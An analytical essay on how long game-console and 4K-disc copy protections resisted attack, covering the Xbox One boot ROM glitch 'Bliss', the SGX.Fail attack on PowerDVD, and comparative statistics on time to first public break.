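The security processor starts in three stages. The first, the boot ROM, is fixed in the chip at the factory, while the other two are in a file that Microsoft can update, according to Xbox One Research's *Bootloaders*. Microsoft could therefore repair a flaw in the second or third stage, but not one in the boot ROM. A boot ROM flaw would also defeat the changing keys, because the boot ROM runs before the console changes them or checks for revoked software. An attacker who controls it can decrypt each new software version as it comes out.

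Microsoft kept this code very small. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* puts it at about 19 kilobytes, and nobody has reported a software bug in it. That left fault injection, for which the designers had also prepared. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* describes most of these defences:

| Defence | What it does to an attacker |
|---|---|
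| No usable reset pin, and no way to slow the clock | Removes methods that hackers had used on earlier hardware |
| Diagnostic output switched off by fuses | Hides how far the startup has got |
| 37 pauses of random length | Moves the instruction he wants to hit to a different moment each time |
| 13 checkpoints and a running hash | Stops the console if the code has skipped a step |
| Error-correcting bits on each instruction | Catches instructions that arrive altered |
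| Memory divided into 12 restricted regions | Confines him if he does take control of part of the code |

The pauses take up about half of the 300,000 or so instructions that the boot ROM executes. An attacker who finds the right moment in one startup will probably miss it in the next.

### The 2024 exploit

The Xbox One runs apps and games in separate virtual machines, and a host system controls both. The first public breaks affected only the virtual machines.

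On 8 June 2024, carrot_c4k3 showed in *Code Execution via Game Script UWP App* that an app in Microsoft's store let owners run code of their choice. Five weeks later, she and another hacker, Lander Brandt, released Collateral Damage, which combined this with a flaw in the Windows kernel to take over the whole virtual machine that runs apps. It worked on three versions of the console's software, on both the Xbox One and its successors, the Xbox Series consoles. By mid-August, Microsoft had patched the flaw and removed the app from its store, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

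The Collateral Damage exploit gave owners roughly what Microsoft already offered in its official developer mode, and it didn't let them play pirated games (De Meo, in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*). One of its developers, posting as landr0id in a 2026 discussion, said they wouldn't consider it a proper hack, because it never reached the host system (crtasm, in *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*).

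In July 2024, other hobbyists went further, using a bug in the game *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* to run code in the virtual machine for games and copy other games off the console after it had decrypted them. Microsoft blocked their first method in an update, but they found a second that worked on two newer versions. landr0id hadn't expected decrypted games to be accessible from that virtual machine.

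| Date | Break | Time since launch | What it did not give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2024 | Owners run their own code through an app | 10 years 6 months | Control of the kernel |
| 15 July 2024 | Collateral Damage takes over the virtual machine for apps | 10 years 7 months | The host system, or pirated games |
| July 2024 | Hobbyists copy decrypted games | 10 years 7 months | A console that would run the copies |
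| March 2026 | Bliss takes over the boot ROM | 12 years 3 months | Later models |

The Xbox One lasted at most about ten and a half years from first sale to first public working break. The usual figure of twelve years is the time until someone took control of the whole console.

### Bliss

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, showed that last attack at the RE//verse conference in March 2026 and called it Bliss. The attacker briefly drops the chip's supply voltage twice during one startup, a technique known as fault injection. The first drop makes the boot ROM skip the step that turns on its memory restrictions, and the second diverts the processor to the attacker's code.

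Bliss gives complete control of the console. Schneier on Security quoted a report that it can load unsigned code at every level, including the hypervisor, and decrypt games and firmware. Microsoft can't patch it. But Gaasedelen did not release a finished tool for playing copied games, and said he wanted the attack to help with repairs and preservation. A hacked console may also have trouble online. One reader in the discussion that crtasm started pointed out that Microsoft's servers can still identify it as a 2013 model, even if they can't detect what it is running.

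The attack affects only that original model. By the end of 2014, Microsoft had switched on monitors that detect sudden voltage drops, so even some later units of the same model may resist the attack. The Xbox One S, the Xbox One X and the Series consoles have further protection. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could use a glitch to disable the monitors, but he has no plans to try.

He began early in 2024. He was already known for work on the first Xbox but had never glitched a chip. He needed an oscilloscope, a logic analyser and instruments he built, and he restarted the console so often that he wore out several flash memory chips. He also used AI extensively to write emulators, which let him test ideas without more hardware. According to Semiconductor Engineering, each of the two glitches worked about once in 100 attempts, so both worked together about once in 10,000, and finding the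 right settings took millions of attempts.

Repeating the attack takes much less equipment. An owner would need a cheap microcontroller, a transistor and enough soldering skill to attach three or four wires and remove some capacitors. The CyberSec Guru reports that the attack then succeeds within one to 30 minutes. (At five attempts a second, 10,000 attempts would take 33 minutes.) The parts cost far less than Chen's $600 target, so the design met it only until someone published a method.

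Bliss still isn't easy to reproduce. A hobbyist called Torus worked on it more or less continuously after the recording of the talk came out. *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, Torus's first post about the attempt, reports success with a preliminary glitch that turns the diagnostic output back on but doesn't give control of the console. One mislabelled capacitor had delayed Torus by a week or two. Like the Xbox 360's reset glitch, Bliss is not a class break, though a modchip could automate the timing.

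### Better engineering or fewer attackers?

Chen credited the Xbox One's design for how long it lasted. Others think it lasted because hackers had little reason to attack it. That explanation applies Steil's theory about hackers' motives to a console he didn't discuss.

One possible explanation is that developer mode reduced the motive to hack the console, because it lets owners install their own apps, including emulators for older consoles. According to Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken*, parts of the community therefore saw hacking as unnecessary. But Microsoft didn't open the mode to the public until 2016, so it can't explain the first two years. It also didn't help people who wanted to pirate games or cheat online. And Collateral Damage took considerable effort to develop but offered little more than developer mode, which suggests that the mode didn't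 satisfy everyone.

Pirates may also have ignored the Xbox One because they could copy the PC versions of most of its games instead. 3DTested's *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* notes that these versions were also better quality. This explanation is more persuasive than the one about developer mode because it applies to the people Microsoft most wanted to stop. But one participant in the crtasm discussion thought that the prestige of beating Microsoft and the chance to use a subsidised console as a cheap computer would still have attracted hackers.

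Bug bounties, which pay hackers to report flaws privately, probably mattered least. Microsoft opened its Xbox programme in January 2020, when the console had already lasted six years. Later that year, Sony started one that covered the PlayStation 4, but hackers kept publishing PlayStation exploits.

Comparing the Xbox One with the PlayStation 4 doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict that hackers would break the PlayStation 4 first. The two consoles came out in the same month with AMD chips, and hackers broke the PlayStation 4's protection much sooner. But it also had no public developer mode and more games that PC owners couldn't play, which gave hackers more reason to attack it.

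The events of 2024 are better evidence that the engineering helped protect the console. Hackers had full control of the virtual machine for apps and could run code in the one for games, yet they don't seem to have found a way from either into the host system. When Gaasedelen took over the console, he had to bypass all its software. But he needed only about two years, even though he was new to glitching. If the same work would have taken two years starting in 2014, someone could have taken over the console in 2016.

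The Xbox One probably lasted twelve years because of both good engineering and weak motives. The engineering meant that a complete break would take a skilled person roughly two years, and nobody had enough motive to spend that time until 2024. The work might have taken much longer in 2014, when Gaasedelen would have had to write his emulators by hand instead of with AI.

Records of failed attempts would help show how much each explanation matters. Engineering would be the main reason if several capable teams had each spent years on the boot ROM and given up, but motive would matter more if Gaasedelen was the first to make a serious attempt. Microsoft's private bug reports would show whether the bounties removed flaws that could have given attackers access to the host system. The later models offer a cleaner test, since they have the same developer mode and most of the same games but stronger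 defences against glitching. If people as capable as Gaasedelen spend two years on an Xbox One S and fail, lack of interest can't be the reason it remains secure.

### Had the trend ended?

Chen said that both the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had gone nearly six years without anyone cracking them for piracy or cheating. That was already doubtful for the PlayStation 4, because fail0verflow had published *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit* in 2017.

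Newer consoles don't suggest that the trend has ended in general either. In September 2026 hackers released an exploit for the PlayStation 5 that works on almost every version of its software and runs the latest games (TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026)). Players were soon boasting of pirating thousands of games. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod* (Barr, 2026) attributes the surge of effort partly to Sony's plan to stop making discs for new games by 2028, which would be another case of a company giving its customers a motive to break its protection. But it also credits new AI tools, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

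In October 2026, about 16 months after the Switch 2 launched, a hacker called pepsipu released a jailbreak for it that needed no modchip, with help from an AI coding agent (Harper, 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*). Nintendo has apparently patched it since (Doolan, 2026, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*).

Steil had claimed that every popular locked system is eventually hacked. The 2013 Xbox One now fits this pattern, but no console could disprove the claim, because the claim has no time limit. A company that sells games needs its lock to hold only while the console earns money. Microsoft stopped making the Xbox One in 2020, more than five years before the Bliss hack.

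## What did Intel SGX add to the protection of 4K discs?

Microsoft chose the Xbox One's parts and wrote its system software, but film studios had no such control over PCs. When the industry introduced 4K discs, under the name Ultra HD Blu-ray, it wanted PC players to keep their keys in a trusted execution environment. Intel had recently begun selling processors with one, called Software Guard Extensions (SGX).

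The first version of AACS did not require PC players to use a secure execution environment, and attackers found its keys in the players' memory. After the licensing body replaced those keys, attackers took the new ones from software updates and the PlayStation 3's firmware, as the researcher Adam Batori recounted in *Full AACSess*, a 2023 conference talk. For 4K discs, PC players therefore had to use a secure execution environment, according to *SGX.Fail*, a presentation by Genkin and Garman from the same year. The only program licensed to play the discs on a PC was PowerDVD, from the Taiwanese company CyberLink. "Landy" had captured decrypted film from an earlier version of PowerDVD in 1999.

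An Intel manager quoted in CyberLink's announcement (2017) said that SGX made it "feasible for content owners to securely release more high quality video".

### How the player got its keys

SGX gives a program a private area of memory, called an enclave, and the processor blocks every other program, including the operating system, from accessing it. Someone who searched the memory of a PC running PowerDVD, as muslix64 had done with an HD DVD player, would find encrypted data instead of the keys. Intel meant this protection to hold even if an attacker controlled everything except the processor. Microsoft made roughly the same assumption about owners of the Xbox One.

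CyberLink couldn't safely put the keys in the program's installation files, because anyone could have studied those files before the enclave started. Instead, the enclave fetched the keys from a server, which had to verify that the request came from a real enclave and not a pirate's imitation.

Attestation was supposed to provide that assurance. The processor signed a statement, called a quote, with an attestation key that SGX hid from the owner. Intel's attestation service then checked the quote and returned a verdict on the machine. According to Intel, if the verdict was acceptable, the server could send secrets over an encrypted connection that ended inside the enclave. This probably explains why PowerDVD 17 needed an internet connection the first time it played a 4K disc, a requirement mentioned in AnandTech's launch article, *CyberLink Launches PowerDVD 17 with UHD Blu-ray and VR HMD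 Support*.

Genkin and Garman stressed that all trust in this exchange depends on the attestation key. An owner who extracts an attestation key can sign a quote for a program running outside an enclave, and the server cannot detect the forgery.

The licensing body also stopped publishing how AACS works. The first version's design was public, so attackers had needed only its keys. For AACS 2, the licensing body made manufacturers sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to the Chaos Computer Club, which hosted Batori's talk. An outsider who obtained a key would still have to work out how to use it. The secret CSS algorithm had leaked through the Xing player, but SGX offered a way to prevent a similar leak, because on a PC the AACS 2 code ran only inside the enclave. Batori thought this was a large part of why almost nothing about the system's design or flaws became public for years.

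### Copies from an unknown source

CDRLabs reported that Pioneer's 4K disc drives, which came with a version of PowerDVD, were due in shops by the end of February 2017. CyberLink released PowerDVD 17 separately on 11 April. In early May a complete copy of a 4K disc, *The Smurfs 2*, appeared on two private file-sharing sites, one of which claimed the copy was the first on the internet (HotHardware's *‘Smurfs 2’ Emerges On Torrent Sites As First Pirated UHD Blu-ray Movie*).

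Nobody has established how the uploaders made the copy. People had recorded films from the HDMI cable before, but this group released an image of the disc itself, which they could not have got from a cable recording. They might have broken the encryption, or somebody might have stolen a copy during production, as Display Daily's *Has UHD Blu-ray Been Cracked?* suggested.

Theft can't explain the copying tools and keys that appeared next. By early October, the Russian company Arusoft was offering DeUHD, a Windows program that copied a growing list of 4K discs. Later that autumn someone published 72 keys for films including *Deadpool* and *The Martian*, and the keys worked in MakeMKV, a free copying program. These films didn't match the discs DeUHD supported, so more than one group apparently knew how to get keys. In December AnyDVD began to accept the published keys too, according to TorrentFreak's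 *AnyDVD Supports UHD Blu-Ray Ripping, While Devices Patch Security Holes*. AnyDVD's original maker, SlySoft, had shut down in 2016 under legal pressure from AACS LA, but the program had returned under new management.

Each of these keys decrypted only one release. In February 2024, Billycar11, a contributor to MakeMKV's forum, wrote in *AACSv2 UHD DRM finally fully cracked?* that the keys had not come from PowerDVD. A key from PowerDVD would have decrypted every AACS 2 disc until the licensing body revoked it, and the forum's users had no such key. Billycar11 offered no proof, but PowerDVD is an unlikely source because in 2017 nobody had yet published a way to extract attestation keys from SGX.

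One plausible source is a standalone player. Someone who had extracted its device keys could use them privately and publish only the keys to individual discs. As arnezami argued in 2007, this would make it hard for AACS LA to learn which player to revoke.

Copying also depended on the disc drive, because the programs worked only with certain "UHD-friendly" models. According to an unconfirmed report, manufacturers were instructed to block this. LG advertised a firmware update for one drive as improving compatibility with 4K discs, but users found that the updated drive could no longer copy them. Some owners went back to older firmware.

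In May 2018 the discs of *Fury* and *The Patriot* introduced AACS 2.1, a revised system that defeated the existing programs. About a month later, Arusoft had a version of DeUHD that could copy them (TorrentFreak's *DeUHD Beats ‘New’ AACS 2.1 UHD Blu-ray Disc Protection*). The company said the main change was extra information for tracing which player had decrypted a copy. If so, the studios had begun to use the kind of tracing they neglected on HD DVD. Arusoft claimed to remove "redundant data" from its copies, but gave no evidence that this defeated the tracing.

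### An old processor and a genuine key

The attack on SGX itself used a flaw called Foreshadow, which researchers published in August 2018. Modern processors save time by running some instructions early. They discard any results that turn out not to be needed. Foreshadow uses traces of this discarded work to read enclave secrets from the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. Intel issued a fix, but machines without it remained vulnerable.

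In late 2022 a team of ten researchers, including Genkin, Garman and Batori, announced an attack they had carried out on a PC with an unpatched Intel Core i7-6820HQ. The project's website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, describes the attack. The team ran PowerDVD on the PC, and it played 4K discs even though the processor was sixth-generation and the stated minimum from CyberLink, PowerDVD's maker, was seventh-generation.

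The machine lacked a required update, which Intel's attestation service reports to servers with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE. PowerDVD accepted machines with that status anyway.

The researchers used Foreshadow to extract the PC's attestation keys, which let them sign their own attestations. They could then run CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX and study all of it. When the code requested AACS 2 keys, the server couldn't distinguish it from code running in a real enclave, and sent the keys.

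An attacker needed an old PC of his own and expert knowledge of side channels, which are unintended signs of what a processor is doing. He didn't need a laboratory or have to open the PC. The researchers did not release the keys, but they said anyone who had them could play 4K discs without SGX.

An attack could have started from many flaws other than Foreshadow. The team surveyed the known attacks on SGX and recorded what each could leak, which processors it affected, and whether Intel or the program's developer had to respond. Because PowerDVD accepted unpatched machines, most of the disclosed flaws still threatened it.

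When a flaw exposes attestation keys, Intel uses a process called TCB recovery, which updates the processor's microcode (the low-level instructions that control how it works) and gives the machine new attestation keys. TCB recovery depends on root keys unique to each chip and stored in fuses. In August 2024 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted two such keys from an old processor. But they were still encrypted, and Mithril Security argued in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that attackers couldn't use them.

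Batori gave the first public description of AACS 2, the disc protection system, at the Chaos Communication Congress, held 27–30 December 2023 (Chaos Computer Club, *37C3*, 2023). He covered how players derive keys and how revocation and tracing had changed since the first version. Earlier that year, Genkin and Garman had said only that they could "potentially" watch films on computers with AMD or Apple processors, but Batori ended his talk by showing a 4K disc playing on an unofficial platform.

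### Why PowerDVD accepted unpatched machines

CyberLink could have refused every machine that Intel reported as out of date. That would have stopped the attack with the unpatched Skylake processor, but it would also have locked out paying customers who might not have known how to fix the problem.

Intel wrote the fix as new microcode, the maker of the PC or motherboard built it into an update for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and the owner then had to install that update. Makers were slow partly because a faulty BIOS update can leave a computer unable to start. The team studied how six motherboard makers responded to six major SGX flaws. SGX.Fail gives the usual delay as almost two months after disclosure, while Genkin and Garman give a range of 37 to 329 days. The range probably describes averages, since some products got an update before disclosure and others never got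 one.

WinDVD's maker had taken about 100 days to repair its own program in 2007, but CyberLink could not repair a processor flaw by updating PowerDVD. Genkin and Garman called the result a "vendor dilemma", in which a company could either accept unpatched machines and risk its secrets, or insist on updates and hope nobody attacked before customers installed them. CyberLink had many customers, often not technical, and the SGX requirement had already excluded many PCs, so the team expected the company to keep accepting unpatched machines.

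A stricter policy would have reduced the risk without removing it, because Intel faced the same dilemma. Researchers told Intel about a flaw called ÆPIC Leak in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022. Two months later, Intel's service still reported affected machines as trusted, even though code for the attack was publicly available. Intel had planned to start rejecting unpatched machines by 7 March 2023. After the SGX.Fail team complained, it moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some machines and to January for popular desktops and servers. For at least 112 days after publication, even a server that accepted only machines that Intel's service reported as trusted could have sent secrets to a vulnerable PC.

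Sahira_Intel, in the forum notice *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date*, attributed one postponement, to as late as April 2023, to feedback from partners and unresolved faults on some of the affected products.

The team also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain service that promises private transactions. Unlike CyberLink, Secret Network kept the same master key in the enclave of every computer that helped to run it. The researchers registered a vulnerable PC for less than a dollar and extracted the key, which could decrypt every past transaction. They warned the developers on 1 October 2022, and by 4 October the network had stopped accepting new computers. It reopened to unaffected processor types a month later.

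Secret Network could freeze the admission of new computers because existing users could carry on in the meantime. A similar freeze at CyberLink would have turned away people who had just bought the program, a drive and a disc. Intel ran one attestation service for both, so any date it chose for rejecting unpatched machines was likely to be too late for Secret Network or too early for CyberLink.

### One clock for SGX and another for the disc

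Batori dates the launch of AACS 2 to 2015, although 4K discs did not go on sale until early 2016. PC playback began about a year later, so AACS 2 and SGX need separate start dates.

| Date | Event | Months after PC playback began |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 2017 | PowerDVD ships with 4K disc drives | 0 |
| May 2017 | First complete copy of a 4K disc | 2 |
| By early October 2017 | DeUHD copies 4K discs | 7 |
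| August 2018 | Foreshadow published | 17 |
| 2020–2021 | Intel drops SGX from new laptop and desktop chips | 42–49 |
| Late 2022 | SGX.Fail announces the attack on PowerDVD | About 69 |
| December 2023 | Batori describes AACS 2 and plays a disc | 82 |
| April 2025 | Licensed 4K playback on PCs ends | 97 |

The whole disc system lasted between a year and a half and two years, from its launch until DeUHD appeared. A copy of *The Smurfs 2* had appeared some months earlier, but its uploaders did not reveal their method. This is the interval that matters to a studio, because a film is just as exposed whether the key came from a PC or a standalone player.

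SGX protected discs for about five years and nine months before it was compromised, if the outline on SGX.Fail counts as public, or six years and ten months if we measure to Batori's fuller description. Software players for the first version of AACS had lasted only eight months.

The longer figure makes SGX look harder to break than it was. Foreshadow was public after 17 months, and PowerDVD went on accepting machines that lacked the fix, so a capable attacker could have done the same work years before the team did. Pirates had little reason to try because, as with the HDCP master key, they already had another way to copy films, whereas the academics wanted to test SGX.

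If the disc keys of 2017 came from a private attack on SGX, then SGX protected PowerDVD for only a few months and the figure is far too high. Whoever first extracted the keys could settle this by showing which device they came from.

On the present evidence, SGX made the PC player much harder to break, because the SGX.Fail team had to attack the processor itself. SGX also helped keep the design of AACS 2 secret, and no key from PowerDVD seems to have circulated among people who copied discs. But SGX protected only one kind of player, and people were copying the films within months of its introduction.

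### Owners who followed the rules

Intel dropped SGX from its Core processors starting with the 11th generation, which reached laptops in 2020 and desktops in 2021. Intel confirmed on a support page that PCs with these chips can't play 4K discs, but didn't explain there why it had dropped SGX. Genkin and Garman described SGX as moving from PCs to servers, where it remains available, so the attacks on SGX may not have been why Intel removed it from PCs.

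CyberLink advised customers to keep using Intel's seventh- to tenth-generation processors. Its support page, *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies on my new Intel*, also told them to check that SGX would still work before updating Windows or Intel's drivers. Customers who wanted to keep watching discs therefore had a reason to put off updates, even though the system's security depended on customers installing them. Brinkmann (2022), in *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs*, suggested backing up the whole computer before trying a new driver.

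By late 2023, the requirements for playing 4K discs on a PC were hard to meet even for an enthusiast. Ruined (2023), a contributor to a Blu-ray forum, listed a suitable Intel processor with built-in graphics, a motherboard with SGX and its own video output, an HDCP 2.2 monitor, a 4K disc drive, and old versions of Windows and PowerDVD. CyberLink had just announced that it would end 4K playback, and the online authentication behind it, in the latest versions of PowerDVD 22 and PowerDVD 365. An update on 25 January 2024 removed the feature from PowerDVD 22, as whatever_gong82 warned other owners in *If you own PowerDVD 22 Ultra, Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray*.

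The last licensed PCs stopped playing 4K discs in April 2025, according to CyberLink. Intel had closed the attestation service for its consumer SGX chips on April 2. That closure is the likely cause, because a server that can no longer verify an enclave cannot safely send it keys. Even customers who kept the right processor and refused every update could have lost the ability to play discs they owned.

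Standalone players and consoles with 4K disc drives were unaffected, and so were people with pirated copies. In *4K BluRay Playback on Windows* (2023), a post on Microsoft's support forum, one owner had complained that illegally downloaded films played well on their PC but discs bought from a shop did not.

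## What do the times show when they are compared?

SGX protected PowerDVD for more than five years, yet people were copying 4K discs about 20 months after the discs went on sale. To compare these cases, the table below gives the time from first sale to the first public working break. For consoles, it includes only breaks that let people run code the maker hadn't approved. Three consoles have two rows each because hackers later broke a deeper part of the console by a different method. The numbers in brackets are months since launch.

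| System | Launch | First published flaw | First public working break | Reach | Repairable? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD (CSS) | Nov 1996 | Oct 1999 | Sep 1999 (34) | Class break | No | Exposed software player, weak cipher |
| HDCP 1 | Feb 2000 (specification) | Nov 2001 | Sep 2010 (at most 127) | Class break | No | Flawed mathematics |
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | May 2002 | May 2002 (6) | Each device | Barely | Key exposed on the circuit board |
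| Xbox 360, hypervisor | Nov 2005 | Dec 2006 | Feb 2007 (15) | Class break | Yes | Programming error |
| Xbox 360, startup | Nov 2005 | Aug 2011 | Aug 2011 (69) | Each device | In later models | Physical attack on the chip |
| HD DVD and Blu-ray (AACS) | Apr 2006 | Dec 2006 | Dec 2006 (8) | One disc, then class break | For new discs | Exposed software player |
| Wii | Nov 2006 | Dec 2007 | Dec 2007, demonstrated (13) | Each device, then class break | In part | Exposed memory |
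| PlayStation 3, system software | Nov 2006 | Jan 2010 | Aug 2010 (45) | Class break | Yes | Programming error |
| PlayStation 3, signing keys | Nov 2006 | Dec 2010 | Dec 2010 (49) | Class break | No | Operational error |
| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | By 2017 | By 2017 (at most 49) | Class break | Yes | Programming error |
| Xbox One, apps | Nov 2013 | Jun 2024 | Jun 2024 (126) | Class break | Yes | Exposed app |
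| Xbox One, boot ROM | Nov 2013 | Mar 2026 | Mar 2026 (148) | Each device | In later models | Physical attack on the chip |
| 4K discs (AACS 2) | Early 2016 | None known | By Oct 2017 (about 20) | One disc | Briefly, for new discs | Unknown |
| SGX in PowerDVD | Feb 2017 | Aug 2018 | Late 2022 (about 69) | Class break | Yes, by refusing old machines | Unpatched PC |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Apr 2018 | Apr 2018 (at most 14) | Class break | In later models | Programming error |
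| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | Oct 2022 | Oct 2022 (23) | Class break, old software only | Yes | Programming error |
| Switch 2 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2025 | Oct 2026 (16) | Class break | Yes | Exposed app |

BD+ and HDCP 2.2 are missing because they were additions to systems already listed.

Several of the times depend on what counts as a break. The Switch 2's time could be one day, because David Buchanan made one display his own graphics the day after launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch*. But he had no control over the operating system's kernel. The October 2026 jailbreak was also limited. Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, explained that it could alter games but not run copied ones, and Harper noted that its effects disappear when the console is switched off.

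The 23-month figure for the PlayStation 5 may understate how long its protection lasted. In October 2022 the modder Lance McDonald could install a game demo but couldn't start it, according to Engadget's *There’s an apparent PS5 jailbreak, but only for old firmware*. If a break counts only when it runs the latest games, the time is 70 months, ending in September 2026.

A flaw is "repairable" if the maker could fix it, even if some owners would not accept the fix. Sony countered the PSJailbreak device with an update, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PlayStation 3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. But Barker (2026) reported in *PS5 Jailbreaks Are Escalating at an Unprecedented Pace* that when hackers released the 2026 jailbreak for older PlayStation 5 software, hobbyists rushed to buy consoles that hadn't been updated.

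### What a median hides

Steil's 2010 table in *Playstation 3 Hacking* gives times for twelve devices. Besides games machines, it includes four Apple products and the dbox2, a pay-TV receiver. In order, the times are 1 day, 11 days, 2 weeks, then 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 12 and 12 months, and finally 4 years. The median is halfway between the sixth and seventh, or 3.5 months. (One of the 12s is the iPod, which Steil lists as "<12". If the iPod fell within two months, the median is 2.5.)

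Adding the Xbox One at 148 months makes thirteen devices, so the median is the seventh time, 4 months. It would be the same if the Xbox One had lasted 13 months or 100 years. The average is much more sensitive and rises from 8.4 months to 19.1, but it describes none of the devices well.

A designer usually needs to know how likely a protection is to last for a particular period. The protection on eight of Steil's twelve devices lasted six months or less, and none lasted five years. Adding the Xbox One makes it one in thirteen that lasted five years. The Xbox One matters most to anyone designing a lock for the long term, because it shows that protection can last that long, but including it barely changes the median.

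The fourteen systems in the larger table lasted a median of about 22 months, six times Steil's figure. Part of the difference comes from the choice of devices, since his list includes an iPad that lasted a day and omits film protections. For some consoles, he also seems to have measured only up to a private success. Even within the larger table, using the later date for the PlayStation 5 raises the median from 22 months to 27.

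### Few cases, and not a fair sample

Even a random sample of twelve devices would be too small to estimate the median survival time precisely. The 95% confidence interval would run roughly from the third-shortest time to the third-longest, which here is two weeks to a year. The share of devices that last for years is even harder to estimate. If a fifth of all locked devices lasted more than four years, a random sample of twelve would still include none of them about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

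The comparison also needs to include systems that nobody has broken yet. Leaving them out, or treating today as the date they failed, makes protections look weaker than they are. Steil's table is a test case because he first showed it in December 2007, when the PlayStation 3 was 13 months old and unbroken.

| Treatment of the PlayStation 3 in 2007 | Average time |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 53.5 months ÷ 10 devices = 5.4 months |
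| Pretend it broke that month | 66.5 ÷ 11 = 6.0 months |
| Divide all the months survived by the number of breaks | 66.5 ÷ 10 = 6.7 months |
| What happened, using Steil's later figure of 4 years | 101.5 ÷ 11 = 9.2 months |

Leaving out the PlayStation 3 would also have suggested that nothing lasted more than a year. The third method is a standard way to include unbroken systems, but its estimate was still too low because it assumes that every device faces the same risk of being broken every month. The PlayStation 3 faced less risk while few people were studying it.

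The same problem exists now with the later Xbox One models and the Series consoles, which Bliss doesn't affect. A count of complete takeovers should list each one's present age as a minimum.

The choice of cases also biases the comparison, because people mostly write histories of protections that failed, and hackers prefer popular devices. Neither table includes the IBM 4758 module, which Anderson's group never managed to break physically. Adding it would lengthen the typical time. Sega's Dreamcast console is also missing from both tables, and adding it would shorten the typical time. When one of Steil's readers noted its absence from Steil's list, another replied that the console played copied discs without any modification, so there had been nothing to hack.

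The recorded times are too long when somebody broke the protection earlier without announcing it. In 2026 a hacker called Jordy found two flaws in the PlayStation 5 and reported them to HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. According to *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026), HackerOne replied that somebody had already reported both. Jordy would not be paid and decided to publish. Without that decision, outsiders might never have learned that at least two people had found the flaws independently.

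Effort also varies so much that a month in one row isn't equivalent to a month in another. The surge of work on the PlayStation 5 was still going on in October 2026, when hackers showed what looked like a kernel exploit for the newest software, ahead of the release of the game *GTA 6* (Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*). Where the length of the work is known, it is far shorter than the time on sale:

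| Protection | Time from launch to the break | Time spent on the successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 5c lock | Nearly 3 years | About 5 months |
| Xbox 360 hypervisor | 12 months, in private | At most 16 days after the flaw appeared |
| HDCP master key | At most 10 years 7 months | Probably months |
| Xbox One boot ROM | 12 years 3 months | About 2 years |

These four cases are also all successes, so they leave out people who tried and gave up. But they suggest that for most of a protection's recorded life, nobody capable of breaking it may have been working on it.

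### What caused the breaks

The breaks in the main table have six known kinds of cause. One is a weak outlying part, which handled secrets or ran code at the edge of the system, where the owner could easily get at it, such as a software player or the wires between two chips. Another is an operational error, a mistake the company made in running the system rather than designing it.

| Main cause | Breaks | Number |
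|---|---|---|
| Weak outlying part | CSS, AACS, Xbox, Wii, Xbox One apps, Switch 2 | 6 |
| Programming error in core software | Xbox 360 hypervisor, PlayStation 3 system software, PlayStation 4, Switch, PlayStation 5 | 5 |
| Physical attack on the chip | Xbox 360 startup, Xbox One boot ROM | 2 |
| Flawed mathematics | HDCP 1 | 1 |
| Operational error | PlayStation 3 signing keys | 1 |
| Unpatched devices | SGX | 1 |
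| Unknown | 4K discs | 1 |

Some breaks could go in more than one row. The CSS cipher was also mathematically weak, but the Xing player exposed it first. The Wii is under outlying parts because the first group to run its own code on one began by shorting address lines to memory outside the processor (fail0verflow). The Switch 2 is there because its jailbreak started from SmileBASIC 4, a programming app in Nintendo's shop. Nintendo has apparently since removed the app from sale, according to Doolan.

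Operational errors have also defeated pay-TV protection. Anderson recounts in *Copyright and DRM* that someone bought a second-hand PC, looked through its hard disk out of curiosity and recovered an operator's deleted subscriber system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts could then write software that imitated a subscriber's card. As with Sony's signing keys, better chips in customers' homes would not have prevented this.

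Only two of the 17 breaks needed a physical attack on the processor. In both, the attacker disturbed the chip through its external connections without opening it. Neither was the first public break of its console, so none of the times to compromise in the table is known to have ended with such an attack. The 4K discs may have been broken that way, but nobody has revealed where their keys came from.

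Attackers choose the easiest method, so the count mainly shows that an easier method than attacking the chips was usually available. It doesn't show that the chips themselves were strong. The two physical attacks came after 69 and 148 months, on consoles whose makers had closed off most of the easier methods.

### Do later designs last longer?

Microsoft's consoles suggest that newer devices last longer, with times of 6, 15 and 126 months. Slides by bushing and colleagues show which of 14 security features each of four consoles had, which allows a rough test of whether more defences help. The first Xbox had four and lasted 6 months, the Wii had eight and lasted 13, and the Xbox 360 had nine and lasted 15. But the PlayStation 3 also had nine and lasted 45 months. One of the PlayStation 3's features was close to worthless, since Sony encrypted every sector of the hard disk with the same key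 and owners could get the console to decrypt any part of it.

AACS is the clearest counterexample to the rule that newer protection lasts longer. It was ten years newer than CSS and had a far stronger cipher and replaceable keys, but it lasted 8 months, compared with 34 for CSS. Sony's consoles don't fit the rule either, since the PlayStation 5 was jailbroken sooner after its release than the PlayStation 3 was.

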